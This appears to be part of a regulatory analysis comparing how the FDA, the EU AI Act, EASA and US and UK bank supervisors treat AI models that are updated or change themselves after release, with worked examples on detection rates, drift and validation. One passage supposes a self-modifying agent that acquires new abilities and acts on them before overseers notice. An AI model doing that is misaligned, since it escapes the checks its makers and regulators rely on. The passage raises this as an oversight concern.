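Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, later added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the device. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of them company researchers, report the results in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

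In a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the new version detected 37 cases and the old one 34. The new version raised 26 false alarms and the old one 29. These differences are small enough to be chance. The plan required only that the new version be no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and the new version met that requirement comfortably.

That margin was 10 percentage points, which is generous for a device that detects 41 per cent of cases, because an updated version could detect almost a quarter fewer and still be within it. If each new version were compared only with the previous one, two such updates would reduce detection to about 21 per cent. The plan prevents this by also requiring every version to meet the original device's targets, which include detecting more than 30 per cent of cases.

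Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot affect it. But the team acknowledges that this was not a new, independent validation. The patients came from studies and registries that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the test does not show how either version performs on current patients and scanners.

### Comparing new devices with the original version

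Section 515C also limits how far performance can decline from one product to the next. If a predicate has a plan, the maker of a new device must compare the new device with the version of the predicate that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version later changed under the plan.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers accept a new device if its detection rate is no more than 3 percentage points below its predicate's. Each device's plan also allows updates to perform up to 3 points below the version the FDA cleared. The table shows the lowest permitted detection rates for three devices, each using the previous one as its predicate.

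| | Compared with the updated predicate (%) | Compared with the predicate before updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Device A when cleared | 90 | 90 |
| Device A after updates | 87 | 87 |
| Device B when cleared | 84 | 87 |
| Device B after updates | 81 | 84 |
| Device C when cleared | 78 | 84 |

The rule halves the decline between devices A and C, from 12 points to 6, because losses from updates do not carry over to the next product. Some decline remains because device B can serve as a predicate even though it is slightly worse than device A.

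An updated device can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later notification. The maker has to summarise the changes it made under the plan, and the FDA needs to understand how the device now performs. The agency does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate, so the comparison with the earlier, fixed version matters more.

The rule disregards improvements as well as losses. If updates raise device A's detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent, a competing device still only has to match the 90 per cent version. Patients could then be offered a new device clearly worse than the one already in use.

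### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used the option. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said its causes had not yet been identified.

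Radiology accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA data up to April 2026, found plans for 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the agency's list. That is about 4 per cent, but the list goes back to 1995, long before plans existed. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use is growing. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, working with more equipment, or improving the algorithm.

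The public can see only part of what the FDA has authorised. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 90 per cent of the plans had a publicly reported list of changes, 83 per cent a modification protocol, 74 per cent a plan for notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. Among devices with a notification plan, 30 per cent used direct correspondence, while 70 per cent relied on changes to labelling or instructions, so a doctor who does not reread these could easily miss an update.

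The radiology review scored public documents from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. Some makers may have given the FDA these details confidentially, but hospitals and outside researchers cannot check them.

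No authorised device is publicly known to learn without a human step. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. In October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues wrote in *AEGIS* that marketed devices were still "generally locked" after authorisation. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the public summaries are too incomplete to rule them out. Fibresolve's update is not an exception, because people developed and tested the new version before its release.

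China's medical products regulator does not allow devices to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). Retraining on new data normally requires a new submission if the resulting change in performance is statistically significant. Under the US plan for the intensive-care software, by contrast, an update can be released without a new submission only if it significantly reduces false alarms.

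### Monitoring or advance approval

Some researchers doubted that advance plans were the right priority even before Congress passed section 515C. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) discuss the "update problem" of whether a regulator that has judged an algorithm safe should authorise only that version or allow the algorithm to keep learning.

Babic and colleagues argue that this choice misses the main risks, which are concept drift, covariate shift and instability. A locked model is exposed to all three. They want regulators to ask whether a model is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. The second requirement in effect limits input sensitivity. They therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on plans for future changes.

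Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that when a model modifies itself, small, often unnoticed changes to its parameters can cause costly mistakes, as can new types of data. They argued that freezing the parameters removes only one source of error.

Alerts from the Epic sepsis model surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic even though the model had not changed, which suggests that locking a model does not keep its behavior stable when conditions change. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) makes the stronger claim that a locked algorithm can do more harm than an adaptive one if its training data are out of date.

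Monitoring is also harder than it first appears. The same researchers acknowledged in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) that reviewing an update becomes much more difficult once regulators consider the people who use the device. Suppose an update makes the intensive-care software detect more episodes but sound more false alarms. If nurses start ignoring it, patients may be worse off, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this.

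*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022) emphasises that performance can vary between sites as well as over time. If every hospital's device adapts to local patients, the national average could stay steady while the device gets worse in a few hospitals. The same ability to adapt is also useful, because a model can adjust to an individual patient's body and to changes in it over a lifetime.

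The existing US reporting system does little to fill the gap. Afdideh and colleagues cite a later study by Babic's group, which examined 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023. It found that concept drift and covariate shift do not count as adverse events, so nobody can report them as such. If a maker has a change plan, the FDA expects it to monitor the device, but the agency's guidance lets the maker choose the measurements and the thresholds for action.

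Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Some people in the debate think the agency's current powers are enough.

Babic and colleagues rightly argue that even a locked model needs monitoring, but monitoring cannot replace tests before release. Suppose a network of hospitals uses a device on 10,000 patients a week, 5 per cent of whom have the condition it looks for. A bad update reduces the share of those cases it detects from 90 to 80 per cent. The device then misses 50 more patients a week, or 150 in total if the hospitals take three weeks to notice. A test on 1,000 stored cases would almost certainly have exposed the fault before any patient was affected.

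A good plan therefore needs both, and Afdideh and colleagues show how they might fit together. Their software decides separately whether to release a new version and whether to raise an alarm about the current one. In one experiment, they trained a new version of a sepsis model on deliberately corrupted data, and its detection rate was 43 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the first version. The software rejected the new version. It also raised an alarm about the current model, which had failed on the corrupted data.

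A plan that keeps the current version whenever an update fails would have left a failing device in use. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but going back may not help if the patients have changed. The maker also needs a rule for restricting the device or taking it out of use.

Afdideh and colleagues tested their drift alarm on real data from two hospitals. It flagged the change of hospital in every batch of at least 500 patients and gave no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. It detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss concept drift.

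### What a list of changes can describe

A list of specific changes can cover self-modification if the list limits which versions of the software can result. Suppose the intensive-care software uses a locked model to give each patient a risk score from 0 to 1, and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds 0.60. The software may move this threshold between 0.55 and 0.65 to suit each patient. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, and lowering it can only add them.

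The maker needs to test just the extremes, as with the vial camera that could shift its readings only within fixed limits. If the software detects enough episodes at 0.65 and gives few enough false alarms at 0.55, it meets both requirements at every setting in between. The FDA's guidance suggests this kind of boundary, and the plan can describe it completely without predicting any individual change.

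Automatic retraining is harder to describe because nobody can list the new parameters in advance. A plan could instead specify a test that the software runs on each new version, and allow it to install only those that pass. The test would need new, correctly labelled cases, and a hospital that sees few episodes of instability could not supply them every night. The maker would also have to persuade the FDA that no person needs to check the results.

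A list of planned changes cannot cover open-ended self-modification. An agent that writes its own instructions and tools can make changes that its maker has not imagined, so the maker cannot describe them in advance, link each to a test or assess how they interact. A minimum accuracy score would not solve this, because it covers only the tasks in the test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) rightly says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

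The FDA has not yet had to decide a case like this. As of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In the FDA's example of the retrained monitor, people noticed that the model had become able to predict instability, and recognised that the plan did not cover predictions. A self-modifying agent could acquire such an ability and start acting on it before anyone noticed.

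## The EU AI Act, aviation and banking

The EU AI Act covers many industries, from lending to recruitment, while aviation and banking regulators have their own rules for models. These sets of rules differ on whether a model may change in use, what evidence they require about variation in its inputs, and who must act when the model changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as a bank's lending model that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. Others are part of products that already need an outside inspection, including many medical devices. The vial camera probably belongs to neither group, because the Act's list of uses does not include checking medicines in a factory.

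A high-risk system may keep learning after it goes on the market. If it does, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible.

A sepsis model can distort its own training data by preventing the outcome it predicts, and a lending model can do so by cutting off the data. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 per cent, and its model predicts 12 per cent for applicants from one district when the true figure is 8. The bank makes no loans there and collects no repayment records, so it has no data to correct the model. It could get that data by lending to a random 2 per cent of these applicants anyway. With 1,000 applications a month, that gives 240 loans a year, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

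Article 15 addresses input variation by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may meet this requirement partly through backup or fail-safe plans. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that both paragraphs demand resilience against disruptions to performance, but also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions and difficulties in applying them. Neither paragraph gives a figure, so the lending bank cannot find out from the Act how far a score may move when an applicant's stated income changes by 1 per cent.

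Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the matching requirement. These standards are late. In the meantime, the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers developers to existing international documents, including the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Under the draft of part 3 of that series, however, the provider would still choose the pass thresholds.

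### Which changes need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

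Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

If the lending model's documentation provides for monthly retraining on new repayment records, within stated limits on the error rate, a retrained version inside those limits needs no new assessment. The provider has to assess the system again if engineers add an unplanned source of data and the error rate rises above the level that the Act's requirements allow, or if the provider starts offering the model to employers for screening job applicants. An unplanned software repair that doesn't affect compliance or purpose needs no new assessment.

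The Act sets no limit on how wide the planned range may be, although the system has to meet the requirements everywhere within it. Providers of lending models carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outsider may never examine the range unless an authority asks for the file. This makes the exemption much easier to abuse in lending than for medical devices in the high-risk group, where a notified body (an inspection organisation designated by a government) takes part in the assessment.

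The provider also has to monitor the system after release. The bank that uses it must watch how it operates, tell the provider about risks and stop using it if necessary. If the bank substantially modifies a model it bought, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. A self-evolving model complicates this division because nobody decides to change it. The provider can't know that a new assessment is required until it notices that the model has moved outside its planned range.

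### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have started. According to the law firm CMS, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the lending model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, including medical devices. CMS says they were postponed because standards and guidance were delayed and national authorities were being set up slowly. Until August 2028, the EU's existing device rules continue to govern changes to AI in medical devices. After that, a manufacturer will need one plan for changes that satisfies both those rules and the AI Act.

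Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers therefore do not have to reassess all their old products at once, but they also have a reason not to retrain an ageing model, even when retraining would make it more accurate.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amendment also changes the EU's main aviation regulation. Lawmakers have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, but the requirements do not apply directly to aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the rules.

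The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened it to comment for three months. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The proposal contains general guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this guidance into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

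Engineers certifying ordinary aircraft software can normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for a network's millions of parameters. Under EASA's learning assurance, they instead control and document the process that produced the parameters. They derive data requirements from the system requirements, collect and check the data, train the model and test it on separate data. They test the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. According to EASA, evidence for this process includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use.

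The evidence on input variation depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned component has to work. The operational domain is a wider description that covers the whole system. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the design domain might specify daylight, visibility of at least 1.5 kilometres and a range of approach angles. It might also include image properties that a pilot would probably not think to list, such as how many pixels the runway fills.

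Testing such a domain thoroughly takes a lot of data. If engineers divide visibility, sun angle, distance and approach angle into five bands each, they get 625 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in each combination is below 1 per cent, they need to test about 300 independent images of it without an error, or nearly 190,000 images in all. Successive frames from one landing are almost identical, so a long video provides far fewer independent images than it has frames.

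Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the agency's framework sets high-level objectives but gives developers little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a design domain for the network. An error at this first step would undermine all the later tests. If nobody listed wet runways at sunset, for example, the network could pass the tests for all 625 combinations and still fail in those conditions.

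Testing alone also cannot demonstrate the level of safety that aviation requires. For failures that could destroy a large airliner, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take the world's airliners decades. Designers therefore avoid making the network the only safeguard. They can add a second sensor that works differently, a monitor that detects images outside the design domain, or a pilot who can abandon the landing.

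EASA's concept paper on these levels of AI covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze. It provides no way to approve a model that keeps learning in flight. Engineers can still retrain a model on the ground and apply to install the new version, so the model is versioned adaptive. The company that holds the design approval must classify the change, and major changes generally need EASA's approval.

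The matching industry standard is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It sets out a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, which manufacturers could use as a common way to show compliance. The project began with models trained offline, so it would not cover models that learn in flight either.

### US banks after the 2011 guidance

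Banks have managed model risk for much longer, because they rely on models to price loans, value investments and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to have competent people outside the development team challenge each model, to compare its predictions with outcomes, and to review it at least once a year. They also asked banks to check how small changes in inputs and parameters affected the output, because an unexpectedly large response could mean that the model was unstable.

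The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps independent challenge, comparison with outcomes and continuing monitoring, but gives banks much more discretion. How thoroughly a bank tests a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines how much business relies on it with how important its purpose is. The guidance sets no fixed interval for reviews, and its passages on testing and validation no longer mention sensitivity analysis. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

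The new guidance does not forbid a model from changing itself, but it lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that determine when a bank should validate the model again. If the model's performance differs greatly from what the bank expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. Banks usually validate a model before first using it, but in an urgent case they may use it before validation with extra controls, such as limits on its use. A bank remains responsible for validating models it buys, even when the seller keeps the code secret.

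Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. This flexibility suits a bank with good statisticians, but it also makes it harder for an examiner to object to a weak test before the model causes a loss.

Generative AI and AI agents fall outside the April guidance because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a coming request for information on how banks use them. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

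According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if new prompts or supplier updates can change it. But the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks.

### UK rules for models that recalibrate themselves

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, addresses self-modification more directly. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* cover "dynamic models", which adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change on their own in response to new inputs. The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

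A bank has to test a dynamic model when the model's changes over a period are material in total. The bank compares the outputs from before and after the changes with actual outcomes, a method much like the FDA researchers' measure of learning.

Some banks objected that repeating tests automatically after every recalibration would take too much computing, especially for trading and pricing models. In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA merged its clause on recalibration into the one on model changes. It still expects banks to control the risk that many small changes add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

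Whether a change counts as material can depend on which version of the model it is measured against. Suppose a bank treats a change of more than 10 per cent in predicted defaults as material, and each monthly recalibration lowers the predictions by 2 per cent. No single recalibration comes close to the limit, but after the sixth, the predictions are more than 10 per cent below those of the last validated version. After a year they are 21.5 per cent lower. If the bank has lent £10 billion, 2 per cent of it will default and the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the true expected loss is £100 million, but the model now predicts about £78 million.

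Small changes can also add up between checks. If the model recalibrates every working day and each step lowers the predictions by 0.2 per cent, it passes the 10 per cent limit after 53 days. A review every six months would find the predictions 22 per cent too low. The PRA warned banks in its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that six-month intervals may be too long for dynamic models. It suggested that they keep a running total of small changes and prepare a replacement model in advance. In extreme cases they might need a kill switch, because a model could deteriorate too abruptly to repair in time.

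The PRA expects banks to use sensitivity analysis to find a model's operating boundaries, the range of conditions in which its performance should be acceptable, and to repeat sensitivity tests as part of monitoring. These boundaries play a similar role to aviation's design domain, but leaving them has milder consequences. When a model is used outside them, the bank should assume that the risk is higher and may restrict the model's use or adjust its output.

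Changing one input at a time can give a misleading picture of a lending model. If engineers raise an applicant's income by half but leave tax and spending unchanged, they may be testing a combination that no real applicant could have. In its 2025 slides, the regulator describes a related flaw in popular methods for explaining models. These methods assume that inputs are unrelated and can rank them wrongly when they are related. The regulator also warns that banks often test models on clean data and then use them on messier data.

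Banks doubt that their present methods will work for generative AI and agents. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants think validation can no longer realistically rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They would put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. That approach works best when outcomes are known quickly. A bank may discover a payment agent's mistakes within days, but it may need a year or more to learn that a lending agent approved the wrong people.

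### Why the answers differ

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA | US bank guidance, April 2026 | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the model change itself in use? | Yes, and planned changes need no new assessment | No route to approval yet | Not forbidden | Yes, if the bank tests changes that add up |
| Evidence on input variation | Resilience to errors and faults, with no figures | Tests across the design domain | The bank decides, according to materiality | Sensitivity analysis to find operating boundaries |
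| Who acts after a change? | The provider reassesses if the change is substantial | The approval holder applies, and the agency approves major changes | The bank decides whether to validate again | The bank retests and escalates breaches |

Much of the difference between aviation and banking comes from how soon an error shows, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether something else can take over. A bank can compare a trading model's forecasts with real prices within seconds or minutes, so it soon has evidence about each new version. Losses may be permanent, but limits on trade size can cap them, and the bank can switch to an older model. An airliner at 200 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute, is about 17 seconds from the ground. A crash cannot be undone, and the crew is an effective fallback only if it notices the error and aborts the landing within that time.

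Lending falls between the two. A bank can reconsider a refused application and return to its previous model overnight, but defaults take months to appear. A lending model that recalibrates daily could therefore go through hundreds of versions before the bank can judge the first. If the speed of feedback were the only consideration, regulators would have more reason to restrict self-modification in lending than in trading. The PRA's principles allow for this difference because each bank decides how often to monitor a model according to its risk. The AI Act handles it less well because Article 43(4) has to cover every kind of high-risk system that learns.

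Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists one of these factors, the reversibility of a decision, among the points US bank examiners may weigh, along with the decision's consequences and the system's autonomy.

The rules also depend on the institutions that enforce them. Bank supervisors can return to a bank year after year, so they can approve less in advance than an aviation agency that certifies a design. US banking agencies also loosened their guidance in 2026, although loans were not defaulting any sooner and losses were no easier to reverse. They cited experience, industry feedback and the wish to fit the rules to each bank's risks.

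Medicines manufacturing doesn't fit this pattern well. The vial manufacturer can weigh samples within days, hold a batch until the results arrive, and have people inspect the vials if the camera fails. It could therefore tolerate more change than an airline, yet draft Annex 22 would exclude self-evolving models from critical uses. The case for allowing more change depends on how long the manufacturer holds each batch. If a shift takes 15 days to detect, as in the earlier control-chart example, a manufacturer that released each daily batch after five days would by then have shipped about ten affected batches.
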